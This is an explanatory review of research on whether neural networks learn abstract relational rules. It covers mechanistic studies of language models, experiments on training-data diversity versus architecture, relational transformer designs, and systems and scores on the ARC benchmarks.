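The best evidence for a rule-like code comes from the ABA–ABB task, but a model may not use the same code for other rules. Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in letter-string analogies (such as changing "i j k" to "i j l") and in verbal analogies based on synonyms and antonyms. The heads that mattered for ABA and ABB overlapped moderately to strongly with those for letter strings, but the correlations were lower or negative for verbal analogies. The model seems to use a similar procedure in different heads rather than one general mechanism for rules.

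A model can also do well on one relation and much worse on another. Minegishi and colleagues made a version of their task in which the samples shared only the number of objects. GPT-5.4's relational rate fell from 100% to 82.5%, and Gemma-4 26B's fell from 99.7% on patterns of colour and size to 57.0%.

Some researchers argue that the mechanisms themselves remain partly tied to content, because the outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads in Llama still contain traces of the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues reply that the rule may occupy its own part of the representation. They trained a classifier to tell ABA from ABB using one set of tokens, and it was more than 98% accurate on a completely different set. This shows that the rule can be read out independently of the tokens, and Wessel's replacements show that it can also control the answer independently of them.

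It is harder to rule out that the results depend on the form of the question. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a few attention heads carry a compact code, called a function vector, for the task shown in a prompt's examples. Inserting this vector made models perform the task on prompts without examples and in ordinary text. Yang and colleagues found that these heads are largely the same as their symbolic induction heads, with a correlation of 0.86 between heads' scores on the two measures.

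Later work found that function vectors are less abstract than this suggests. According to *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), they change when the same relation appears in a multiple-choice question instead of an open-ended one. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared the heads with the largest causal effects with the heads whose activity best matched the concept in a similarity analysis. In Llama-3.1 70B, the representations from the causal heads clustered by question format, while those from the concept-matching heads clustered by concept. The heads that most affect the answer therefore don't necessarily have the most abstract representations.

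These results are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues, who varied the tokens but kept one layout for their ABA and ABB prompts. A code can be the same whichever tokens fill the roles and still depend on how the prompt presents them. It can also contain traces of the prompt's format and still work in other formats, as function vectors did in ordinary text. A direct test would be to take the code for ABA from one layout, insert it into an ABB prompt in another, and measure how often the model's answer flips.

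Behaviour also depends on content. Griffiths and colleagues note that world knowledge interferes with judgements of logical validity in both people and language models. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the leftover token information causes such errors. Even if it does, requiring a rule-like mechanism to be perfectly independent of content would be too strict, because human reasoning would fail that standard too.

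## Experiments that change the training and keep the architecture

If a network fails to learn a rule, the cause may be its architecture or its training. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the architecture and changing what the network learns from. If the network then learns the rule, its architecture did not cause the failure.

### Descriptions and programs in the tile game

Kumar and colleagues tried this in 2022 with their 4 × 4 version of the tile-revealing game. They trained their LSTM agent only on boards made by people, yet it did better on the network-generated control boards, while people did better on the boards made by people.

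The researchers then gave the agent a second task during training. While it played, its first layers also had to predict a list of numbers, ψ, that summarised the complete board. The agent now learned by minimising

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + c\,\mathrm{MSE}(\hat\psi, \psi)$$

Here L_PPO is the original loss, which depends on the points earned; ψ̂ is the agent's prediction; MSE is the mean squared error; and c is the weight given to the second task. The extra layers that made the prediction were not used to choose tiles, so the architecture used to play the game did not change.

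The study compared several kinds of summary. People wrote 9 to 12 descriptions of each board, often using concepts such as lines, shapes and letters, and a language model turned each description into 768 numbers. Synthetic descriptions listed the row and column of every red tile. Other summaries were programs from DreamCoder, a system that searches for short programs. These drew each board by moving a pen around the grid with basic commands such as "move" and "left". In one version, DreamCoder could also save a sequence it often reused, such as one that draws a U shape, as a new command. As a simpler control, another agent predicted the colours of all the tiles directly.

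The table shows which boards each agent did better on. The test boards were new to the agents. The score was again the number of wrong tiles relative to the nearest-neighbour heuristic.

| What the agent also learned to predict | Better on | p |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Control boards | < 0.0001 |
| The colour of every tile | Neither | 0.252 |
| Synthetic descriptions | Control boards | 0.0016 |
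| People's descriptions | People's boards | < 0.0001 |
| Programs with basic commands only | Neither | 0.11 |
| Programs with learned commands | People's boards | < 0.0001 |

The agent that learned from people's descriptions did better than the original agent on people's boards (p < 0.0001) and worse on the controls (p = 0.021), so the descriptions changed its bias instead of improving its play in general. Predicting every tile also helped on people's boards but did not produce the human preference. That improvement shows that points alone had been a poor training signal.

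Kumar and colleagues attribute the effect to abstraction. The phrase "a line along the top" is shorter than a list of four tile locations, and a learned command shortens a program in the same way. Boards with short human descriptions also tended to have short programs, but only when DreamCoder could save new commands. In an additional control, summaries from an ordinary network that had learned to fill in hidden tiles improved play without favouring people's boards.

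The original agent is an imperfect baseline because the researchers tuned its settings separately. For instance, it learned from batches of 16 examples, while the co-trained agents learned from batches of 256. The co-trained agents all shared one set of settings, so different settings cannot explain the differences among them. The researchers trained 15 agents of each kind, so the results do not depend on a single run.

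The LSTM's preference for metamers in the larger tile game is therefore hard to attribute to its architecture, because the same kind of network can acquire the human preference if its training directs it towards the right concepts. Those concepts came from people, or from a program-writing system whose designers had chosen its basic commands, so the agent did not discover them by itself. The study also tested only an LSTM, and a preference for people's boards is weaker evidence that an agent has learned a rule than a test of which tiles it can infer.

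### Swapping the rule in one prompt

Li and Webb varied the training data much more systematically. They trained transformers from scratch on prompts that contain one complete triplet and the first two items of another. The prompts used arbitrary tokens, but with syllables in their place, the correct answer is "wo" after "ga ti ga, wo fe" and "fe" after "ga ti ti, wo fe".

A correct answer does not reveal whether the network used the rule, so they measured the flip rate. For the prompt "ga ti ga, wo fe", the procedure is as follows:

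1. Run 1,000 ABA prompts and average the network's activity at the third token. Call the average e_ABA.
2. Do the same with 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens to get e_ABB.
3. Present "ga ti ga, wo fe". At the third token, replace the activity z in every layer with z − e_ABA + e_ABB.
4. Count a flip if the answer changes from "wo" to "fe".

Suppose the averages are (4, 1) for ABA and (4, −1) for ABB, and the activity for this prompt is (7, 1). The replacement changes it to (7, −1). Only the second number, which distinguishes the rules, changes, while the first, which varies with the syllables, stays the same. If later layers use the second number to determine the answer, the network should now output "fe".

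Both sets of prompts contain the same tokens in the third position, so the difference between the averages does not encode particular tokens. If the network had memorised what to do after each triplet, it would have no common code for the swap to change. Li and Webb ran this test on 400 prompts for each trained network.

### How varied the data has to be

The flip rate depended strongly on the variety of the training data:

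| What Li and Webb varied | Flip rate with less variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different training prompts | Near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Size of the vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | Close to 100% from 500 |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with two | 95% with ten |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | Near 0% when all were | 98% when none were |

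When trained on few prompts, the transformers learned those prompts but failed on new ones, so they didn't have any general solution.

The vocabulary result is more informative because the transformer trained on 100 tokens already answered at least 95% of new prompts correctly when its flip rate was 5%. It apparently did so without a shared representation of the rule at the third token.

The early solution may have been to memorise triplets. With 100 tokens, there are 100 × 99 = 9,900 ordered pairs, and so 19,800 ABA and ABB triplets. In two million training prompts, each triplet appears about 100 times, which is often enough to memorise which rule it follows. With 500 tokens, there are 499,000 triplets, and each appears about four times. With 10,000 tokens, there are almost 200 million, so most never appear. Li and Webb say only that the early solution was based on simple token statistics,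 so memorisation is only one possibility.

With a vocabulary of 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate eventually rose sharply if training continued long after the network had reached high accuracy. The size of the network affected this delay. With 50 tokens, a transformer with 86 million weights had a flip rate of 0% when its accuracy levelled off, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as much training. For a transformer with half a million weights, the rate was already 96% when its accuracy levelled off. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut.

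In the comparison between two and ten rules, the ten rules also had five positions instead of three and included patterns with three different tokens, such as ABCBA. Each such pattern can take 970,200 forms with a vocabulary of 100. The higher flip rate could therefore come partly from the larger number of possible examples.

### A shortcut that ordinary tests miss

Li and Webb created the role-token bias by letting some tokens appear only as A or only as B during training. Suppose "ga" is always an A and "ti" is always a B. A network can then get every answer right from the last syllable alone, choosing ABA for "ga ti ga" and ABB for "ga ti ti", without comparing any syllables.

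Reversing the tokens' roles exposes this shortcut, which stays hidden on new prompts with the same bias. "Ti ga ti" follows ABA, but a network that treats "ti" as a sign of ABB will give the wrong answer. With 100 tokens and complete bias, the transformers failed this test. Accuracy on new prompts with the same bias stayed near the maximum even when every token had a fixed role, while the flip rate fell from 98% to near 0%.

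Transformers trained on a larger vocabulary passed the test at every level of bias, even though the shortcut was still perfectly reliable in training. To use the shortcut with thousands of tokens, a network would have to learn each token's role separately, and comparing the tokens is probably easier.

Variety in training also helped on a second task, which requires the network to match a name to its attribute. After "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the answer is "tall". Li and Webb again swapped internal codes, this time those for the first and second pairs. The flip rate was 23% with five tokens and near 100% with every larger vocabulary. It fell from 100% to 44% as the role-token bias became complete.

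### Removing parts of the transformer

Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that seem useful for handling rules, to test whether its design was needed. They trained all these networks on a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens.

| Network | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 100% |
| Separate feedforward weights for each position | 100% |
| One matrix for queries, keys and values | 100% |
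| A small MLP instead of the dot product in attention | About 90% |
| Plain MLP without attention | 100% in all five runs |

The plain MLP took about 40,000 training steps to reach top accuracy and the transformer about 20,000. The transformer did not necessarily need less computation, though, because it had 94 million weights to the MLP's 17 million and applied most of them at every token. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* compared networks by total computation and found that MLPs had the advantage on relational tasks.

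Li and Webb conclude that data diversity matters most and that architectural biases are not necessary. Their results support the claim that attention and dot products are unnecessary, but their MLP still had helpful structure. It used the same embedding for a token at every position and reused that embedding to produce the answer, unlike the MLP that Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved cannot generalise to unseen symbols. Li and Webb's test tokens also came from the training vocabulary.

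The flip rate also means something slightly different for the MLP. In the transformer, the activity at the third token contains no information about the two items that follow, so the swap can change only what the network inferred from the example. The MLP mixes the whole prompt together, and the swap affects all of it, so it could change a decision such as "output the first of the last two items". That decision would still be independent of the tokens, but it is closer to an answer than to an inferred rule.

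### Why five objects are a different case

A simple count shows why these results and those of the small-data tests can both be true, although they seem to conflict. In the small-data tests, the ESBN stayed at 95% or above after training on only five characters, while ordinary networks fell far behind.

Suppose a network has to sort ordered pairs of 100 objects into "same" and "different". There are 100² = 10,000 pairs, and training on all pairs of five objects covers 25 of them. A network that receives the objects themselves could fit those 25 pairs and still label each of the other 9,975 either way. If the network instead receives only the result of comparing the two objects, it has two cases to learn, and the 25 training pairs include both. When training covers all pairs of the 100 objects, any network that fits the training data labels every pair correctly.

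An architecture can thus exclude wrong solutions before training starts, while varied data excludes them during training. The claim that architecture is unnecessary applies to training on varied data, and the claim that it decides the outcome applies to training with five objects, where the data excludes very little. Li and Webb's smallest ABA–ABB vocabulary had 50 tokens, and they did not test a network with a relational bottleneck, so their experiments do not cover the conditions in which the ESBN had its largest advantage.

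The same reasoning applies to the relational tasks in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, where every network trained on an endless stream of new examples. William Tong and Cengiz Pehlevan expect transformers and other networks with stronger built-in biases to do better when data is limited, though they did not test this. Even with endless examples, no network trained only on items in clockwise order could handle a random order, including the one with a relational bottleneck.

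The count of open pairs exaggerates the problem for ordinary networks, because training does not pick among the possible solutions at random. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan changed which solution the same MLP found by changing two settings. They divided its output by a number γ and multiplied its learning rate by γ². Larger values of γ force training to change the hidden layer more. With γ = 1, their estimate of the accuracy on unseen symbols depends only on L, the number of training symbols:

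$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1+\Phi(s)}{2}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{2L(L-1)}{13(\pi-2)}$$

Here s is positive, and Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below s. The formula gives about 91% with three symbols and 97% with five. It does not apply to two symbols, for which the prediction is 75%. An ordinary network can therefore do well with five objects if its settings are right and each object is a random vector.

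The settings also mattered when the MLP received images. On pairs of random bit patterns, MLPs with a large γ needed fewer training patterns and handled larger images without losing accuracy. But these patterns could occupy only fixed cells. An image three cells wide has nine cells, which allow 36 pairs of positions, far fewer than in the 2018 images on which many convolutional networks failed. On photographs, where "same" meant that two pictures belonged to the same category, the largest γ gave the worst result, possibly because the network overfitted its training images.

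With five objects, architecture therefore helps, but how much depends on the training settings and the data. A relational bottleneck gives the right solution an advantage under a wide range of settings, while an ordinary network seems to need favourable settings, well-separated inputs or more varied data to reach it.

### Rankings learned in weights or in context

Training can differ in where the information comes from as well as how varied it is. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* using transitive inference, which means concluding that A ranks above C from "A ranks above B" and "B ranks above C". They used the same transformer design throughout, with two layers of attention, and seven pictures ranked from A to G.

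In one version, the ranking never changed during training, so the network could store it in its weights. In the other, every prompt had a new ranking and listed all the neighbouring pairs, so the network had to use the prompt, which is called in-context learning. In both versions, the network was trained only on questions about neighbouring pairs and then tested on pairs further apart.

The network that stored the ranking in its weights made transitive inferences and was more accurate for items further apart in the ranking. The in-context network found the matching pair in the prompt and copied its answer. It was at chance on pairs that were not in the prompt, such as B and D, but did better on pairs that included A or G. Those pairs required no chaining, because A always ranks higher and G always ranks lower.

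When Geerts and colleagues included questions about distant pairs in training, the in-context network learned to answer them, so its earlier failure did not show that the architecture was incapable of transitive inference. Training only on neighbouring pairs had rewarded nothing beyond copying.

More surprisingly, training on a different task could supply the missing bias. The researchers trained the same architecture on linear regression, where the network has to infer a linear function from the input-output pairs in each prompt. It then made transitive inferences from a prompt, although it had never been trained on rankings.

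They attribute this to the way linear methods give every item a score. Suppose we are told only that A exceeds B by 1, B exceeds C by 1, and C exceeds D by 1. The smallest scores that fit are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. A then exceeds C by 2 and D by 3, although neither pair was given. Pairs further apart also differ more in score, so they are easier to judge.

However, the network with the fixed ranking did not learn a fully abstract rule. It had scores for seven particular pictures, so it could handle new pairs of those pictures but would have no score for an eighth. A network that reads the ranking from the prompt can apply its procedure to any pictures, which is closer to the ABA rule.

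Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, found that one network can learn both geometric and algebraic inference. They trained transformers to write out intermediate steps before answering. Accuracy rose with the distance between items in a familiar ranking, but fell with distance in a new ranking given in the prompt, because the network had to chain more facts. Forty people and 15 of 18 large language models showed the same two patterns.

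The methods relied on different parts of the transformers. Erasing the direction that encoded rank in the transformers' internal activity greatly reduced accuracy on familiar rankings but largely spared step-by-step reasoning. Removing two attention heads that read the prompt greatly impaired step-by-step reasoning instead, with much less effect on familiar rankings.

Russin and colleagues then trained networks on 100 rankings of the same items and varied how often each ranking appeared, with the kth most common appearing in proportion to k^(−α). When α = 0, all rankings are equally common, and at larger values a few dominate. Networks trained on more evenly distributed rankings did better on new rankings and worse on familiar ones.

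Networks did well at both when α was between 2 and 4. By the formula, the most common ranking makes up 61% to 92% of the training data in that range. A network can therefore learn a flexible procedure from mostly repetitive data, as long as enough of the rest contradicts the common ranking.

### Rules with unfamiliar lengths

Varied training helps with some things more than others. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small invented languages, each presented through examples in the prompt. In one language, "fep" might mean a red disc and "blicket" might mean "repeat three times", so "fep blicket" would mean three red discs. They reported that the transformer generalised as systematically as people do.

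Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, noticed that every rule in the transformer's training had produced between two and eight discs. When they replaced "three times" with other numbers, the transformer could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even once. It failed outside that range even when it only had to copy the answer from the prompt.

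They then retrained the transformer with different mixtures of lengths. When they left out rules that produced four discs, the transformer could not reliably learn those rules in the test, although it had been trained on shorter and longer ones. Making all lengths from two to eight equally common did not help either, and the resulting network barely generalised.

The network's accuracy also depended on details that should not matter. For one complex type of phrase, it was 62% when green was the colour shown only by itself in the examples, but 16% when yellow was. Shuffling the examples raised both figures but left a large gap.

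These results limit what one can conclude from Li and Webb. Their data had up to 10,000 different tokens, but every ABA or ABB prompt had the same length, so nothing in training favored a solution independent of length. Lake and Baroni's transformer was trained on only seven lengths, which cover the possible lengths about as sparsely as five characters cover the possible characters. Training on more lengths might solve this problem too, but the experiment that left out one length shows that a small gap can be enough to cause failure.

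Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the new lengths. They expect that people would easily fill the gap at length four, which seems likely, and they take the failures as evidence that neural networks still lack systematic reasoning. That conclusion is broader than their experiments, in which they changed the training of one small transformer and tried no other architecture.

*Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) suggests that the amount of variety in the training data can matter less than what the data requires a network to learn. The researchers looked for starting weights that would help an LSTM learn simple formal languages from few examples. One such language contains "ab", "aabb", "aaabbb" and so on, which a network can handle by counting. Training on one well-chosen language could help as much as training on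 5,000, provided that it encouraged the network to develop a useful mechanism such as a counter. Even the single language provided some variety, because the researchers kept changing which symbols stood for a and b.

The benefit also depended on the architecture, because the network had to be able to form the mechanism the task required. It disappeared when Goodale and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a similar network that cannot count in the same way.

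## Whether relational designs help on larger tasks

Language tasks and open-ended puzzles require information about the items as well as their relations, so designs for larger tasks usually keep the items' features and add the relations.

A strict relational bottleneck can still work if the items can be recovered from their relations, which is easier for numbers than for words. Segert and Cohen (2023), in *Beyond Transformers for Function Learning*, gave a transformer only the differences between points on a curve and trained it to predict how the next point would differ from each earlier one. If the points so far are 3, 5 and 7, a predicted difference of 2 from the last point gives 9. They report that this helped the transformer extend simple curves.

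### The Dual Attention Transformer

Altabaa and Lafferty (2024), in *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures*, introduced the Dual Attention Transformer (DAT), in which relational heads collect comparisons between items while ordinary heads collect the items' features. A relational head can select items by one criterion and compare them by another. Take the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are missing". Suppose that a head working on "are" gives "keys" a weight of 0.9 and "cabinet" a weight of 0.1, and that one comparison is 1 if two words agree in number and −1 if they don't. The head then collects

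$$0.9\times 1 + 0.1\times(-1) = 0.8$$

If the sentence had "is" instead of "are", the result would be −0.8. "The dogs near the house are" and "The dogs near the house is" would also give 0.8 and −0.8, so a later layer could learn that 0.8 means correct agreement, whatever the nouns are. But the layer could also learn to rely on particular nouns, because the ordinary heads still supply their features. The proof that rules carry over in similarity-matrix networks therefore doesn't cover the DAT.

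On the Relational Games, the DAT needed fewer examples than a standard transformer, especially for judging whether two rows had the same pattern. It generally beat PrediNet and the Abstractor but did slightly worse than CoRelNet. A version with only relational heads did slightly better than one with both kinds, so keeping the items' features reduced performance only slightly even when the task did not need them.

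The DAT also did better on school mathematics problems, though the size of the gain is uncertain. On linear equations, the largest DAT got 73.1% of the characters right and the largest transformer 53.2%. But a transformer half that size got 64.0%, so the larger one probably trained badly. On adding polynomials, where the transformer improved with size, the largest DAT got 88.7% and the largest transformer 87.6%.

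For language modelling, Altabaa and Lafferty trained both designs on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. The table shows perplexity (lower is better).

| Approximate size | Standard transformer | DAT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million weights | 16.94 | 16.09 | 5.0% |
| 750 million weights | 14.65 | 14.31 | 2.3% |
| 1.3 billion weights | 13.63 | 13.43 | 1.5% |

The DAT had slightly fewer weights at each size, so extra capacity does not explain its advantage. The advantage shrank as the models grew, although all of them trained on the same amount of text. Three sizes are too few to predict results for today's much larger models, but they give little reason to expect a large gain there. Perplexity averages over every word, so these figures can't show whether the DAT improved at rules or at something else.

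### Relational attention with little training text

Brasoveanu and colleagues tested specific language skills in a September 2026 entry to the BabyLM challenge, in which models train on small amounts of text such as child-directed speech, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles. For their main comparison, they trained models with 12 layers of 12 heads each on 10 million words. The main DAT version had nine ordinary heads and three relational heads in each layer.

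The most relevant test, BLiMP, has 67 types of sentence pair. The two sentences in each pair differ in one grammatical point, and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The best DAT configuration scored 70.66% and the best standard transformer 68.16%, each averaged over three runs.

The gains were largest for subject–verb agreement, quantifiers and island effects, which are limits on where a question word can come from. For example, English allows "What did Mary eat?" but not "What did Mary eat bread and?" Gains on word meaning were smaller, as one would expect if relational heads help with structure, because agreement holds whatever the nouns are. But BLiMP does not withhold words from training as the object tests withhold characters, so it does not show that the rules carry over to new words.

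Standard transformers were slightly better than the DAT at predicting how long people take to read each word. On COMPS, which tests knowledge such as whether robins or penguins can fly, both designs scored about 52%, close to chance.

Adding more relational heads did not help either. In a separate series of runs, the model with six relational heads out of twelve scored highest on BLiMP, at 70.33%, while models with nine or eleven scored 68.22%. The model with only one scored 69.67%. The model with three scored 69.70% in this series and 70.66% in the main comparison, although the published settings look the same, so differences of a point mean little.

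One relational head in twelve seems to give more than half of the advantage over a standard transformer. Perhaps one is enough, but the two designs also differed in their starting weights and usually in the activation function of their feedforward layers. A DAT with the other activation function still scored 70.04%, so the activation function probably explains little of the advantage. The starting weights are harder to rule out as a cause.

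Brasoveanu and colleagues also contradict an earlier result. Altabaa and Lafferty had found that the DAT modelled simple stories no better than a standard transformer when its relational heads used the Abstractor's simpler attention. In the BabyLM tests at 10 million words, the simpler version did as well as the full one. At 100 million words, the full version did better on six of seven measures, but each version was run only once. In another pair of runs, training with the full version failed and left the model near chance on BLiMP's companion tests of knowledge, while the simpler version trained normally.

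The researchers' best model trained on 100 million words ranked sixth of 55 entries overall and scored 79.49% on BLiMP, against 74.73% for the challenge's GPT-2 baseline. This is weak evidence about relational attention, because the model also had three times as many weights as the baseline and a different training method. Changing only the training method in a 12-layer DAT made a 1.7-point difference, not much smaller than the 2.5-point difference between architectures at 10 million words.

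### Vision-style transformers on ARC

The coloured-grid puzzles that researchers also used to test Gemma-4 come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle has its own rule, shown in a few pairs of input and output grids. In one puzzle, the output is a grey diagonal whose direction depends on whether the input has two colours or three. ARC thus tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule, not just apply a familiar one to new objects.

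In *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) removed the shortage of examples by generating a million for each of 400 puzzles. They trained a separate small transformer on each puzzle and counted an answer as correct only if every cell was right.

| Version | Test grids solved |
|---|---|
| Plain vision-style transformer | 18% |
| With two-dimensional layout: markers for row ends and grid borders, and separate codes for row and column | 66% |
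| ViTARC: also with codes for relative position and for objects, and a learned balance between position and colour | 75% |

Training on a million examples did not make up for a poor representation of the grid. The plain transformer received the cells as one long list, so, like the transformer in the tile-revealing game, it had to discover which cells were neighbours. Many of its outputs had the wrong size. In tests on 100 of the puzzles, the codes for relative position contributed most to the final improvement. The object codes came from a standard image-processing program, so the network did not have to find the objects.

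Li and colleagues trained one three-layer plain design for a single pass through the data, which is too little to support their conclusion that the plain design is incapable of uncovering these simple rules. Their results do show that architecture can matter even when data is plentiful, at least when the wrong architecture hides the layout the rule depends on. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the results do not show that ViTARC can infer a rule from a few examples, which ARC requires.

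*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) comes closer to the original task. It first trains a vision-style transformer on many puzzles and then uses test-time training, which adjusts the weights on a new puzzle's own examples before the network answers. Test-time training makes 100 passes through the data, at about 0.7 seconds each. The network's score therefore depends on what it learns during the test as well as on its architecture and earlier training.

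### What made the Hierarchical Reasoning Model work

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore company Sapient, attracted wide attention in June 2025 because it reached 41% on the original ARC puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) with only 27 million weights. Its developers credited a brain-inspired architecture in which a slow recurrent module plans and a fast one works out details. An outer loop feeds the network's answer back in so that the network can refine it several times.

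ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested this explanation. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, first measured HRM on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32%, and on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where it scored 2%. Its researchers then changed one part of the system at a time:

| Change | Result on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
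| Allow one refinement instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Raise the number of loops from one to eight | Score doubles |
| Train with 16 loops but answer after one | Over 15 points higher than training with one loop |
| Train only on examples from the puzzles used in the evaluation | 31% instead of 41% |
| Make 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss |

HRM's architecture therefore contributed little. Even the 5-point gap may overstate the architecture's benefit, because HRM used more computation than the transformer and the researchers did not tune the transformer's settings. Refinement mattered much more, mainly during training.

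The altered copies, called augmentations, are rotated, reflected or recoloured versions of a puzzle. They were essential, though using only 30 came within 4% of the best result. Recolouring a puzzle changes the items but keeps the rule, so it is harder to succeed by memorising colours. Recolouring resembles the varied vocabularies that led small transformers to develop a shared code for ABA and ABB.

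When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives the input grid and a code number for the puzzle, but not the example pairs. It must have stored the puzzle's rule in its weights while training on those examples, so it cannot attempt a puzzle whose code was not in its training. ARC Prize compares this process to writing a program for each puzzle into the weights. HRM kept about three quarters of its score when the researchers removed all puzzles from training except those it was tested on, so most of its success came from learning these particular rules rather than from a general skill learned on other puzzles.

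### Smaller networks with similar scores

Later systems make it even harder to credit HRM's architecture:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| HRM, hidden puzzles | 32% | 2% |
| Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) | About 45% | About 8% |
| Vakde's small transformer | 44% | 7% |
| CompressARC | About 20–34% | About 4% |

TRM, which won ARC Prize's 2025 paper award, replaces HRM's two modules with a single network of about 7 million weights that repeatedly refines its answer. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* matched TRM's score with a small ordinary transformer, trained from scratch in an hour and a half on the puzzles' examples. CompressARC trains on one puzzle at a time, with no other data. All these systems learn the test puzzles' rules by training on the examples. Their scores do not all come from the same set of puzzles, so small differences between them mean little.

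Voting raises some of the scores. The system solves many altered copies of a puzzle, reverses the alterations and submits the most common answer. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) found that voting accounts for a substantial part of TRM's score, although ARC Prize had found only a limited effect in HRM.

A simple case shows how voting can raise a score without improving the network. Suppose each answer is right with probability 0.4, errors are independent, and no two wrong answers are the same. With five votes, the right answer wins whenever it appears at least twice, which has probability

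$$1 - 0.6^5 - 5\times 0.4\times 0.6^4 \approx 0.66$$

Accuracy rises from 40% to 66%, although the network is the same. The gain would be smaller in practice, because a network tends to repeat its errors.

### General models in 2026

General models and the systems built on them now score far higher than these small networks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best competition entry reached 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in results released on December 4, 2026, up from 24.03% a year earlier. Three other teams passed 85%.

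ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games that have no stated rules or goals. The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people need on their first try. A score of 100% means the agent completes every level at least as efficiently as people do.

| Date of report | Model | Set-up | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's | 7.78% |
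| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's | 62.7% |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | 100% |

Zeng, Wang and colleagues report the July score in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and ARC Prize reports the September score in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. EconoTimes (2026) gives both Astra scores, and Faisal reports the December score.

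So the same model can score 62.7% or 99.9% depending on its harness, the software that passes it observations and manages its records. Zeng and colleagues found an even larger difference on the public games, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% in the ordinary set-up and 95.35% with their harness. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened, and use it to plan. They reran games with low scores and kept the better result, which explains some of the gain but surely not most of it.

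Memory was another large factor. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. This comparison is a better test of memory than the tile-revealing game, where uncovered tiles stayed visible and an agent had little to remember. But GPT-5.6 stores explanations and plans in words, while the Episodic Planning Network stores embeddings of single events, so the result does not show that the network's design would help on ARC-AGI-3.

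### Why the score does not locate the rule

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. For the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, several agents based on an open language model write and test programs, and another component inspects and revises their answers. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, each agent keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Frieder attributes the result to many design, inference and training choices rather than to any single component.

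In such a system, the rule of a game may be stored in a file or a program outside the network. The network still has to generate candidate rules, but the tests can filter out its wrong ones, so the system may succeed even if the network is often wrong. In HRM, by contrast, the rule has to be in the weights. Two systems with the same score can therefore store the rule in different places and have learned it in different ways.

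The scores of commercial models are even harder to interpret. Li and colleagues point out that OpenAI did not disclose o3's architecture or how much computation it used to reach 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. Even with full details, a score would not show how much the network contributed and how much came from its training, memory and harness. Replacing one part and keeping the rest, as ARC Prize did with HRM, can measure how much that part matters. Finding the rule inside the network takes a further intervention, such as removing relational heads from Gemma-4 and testing it on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.
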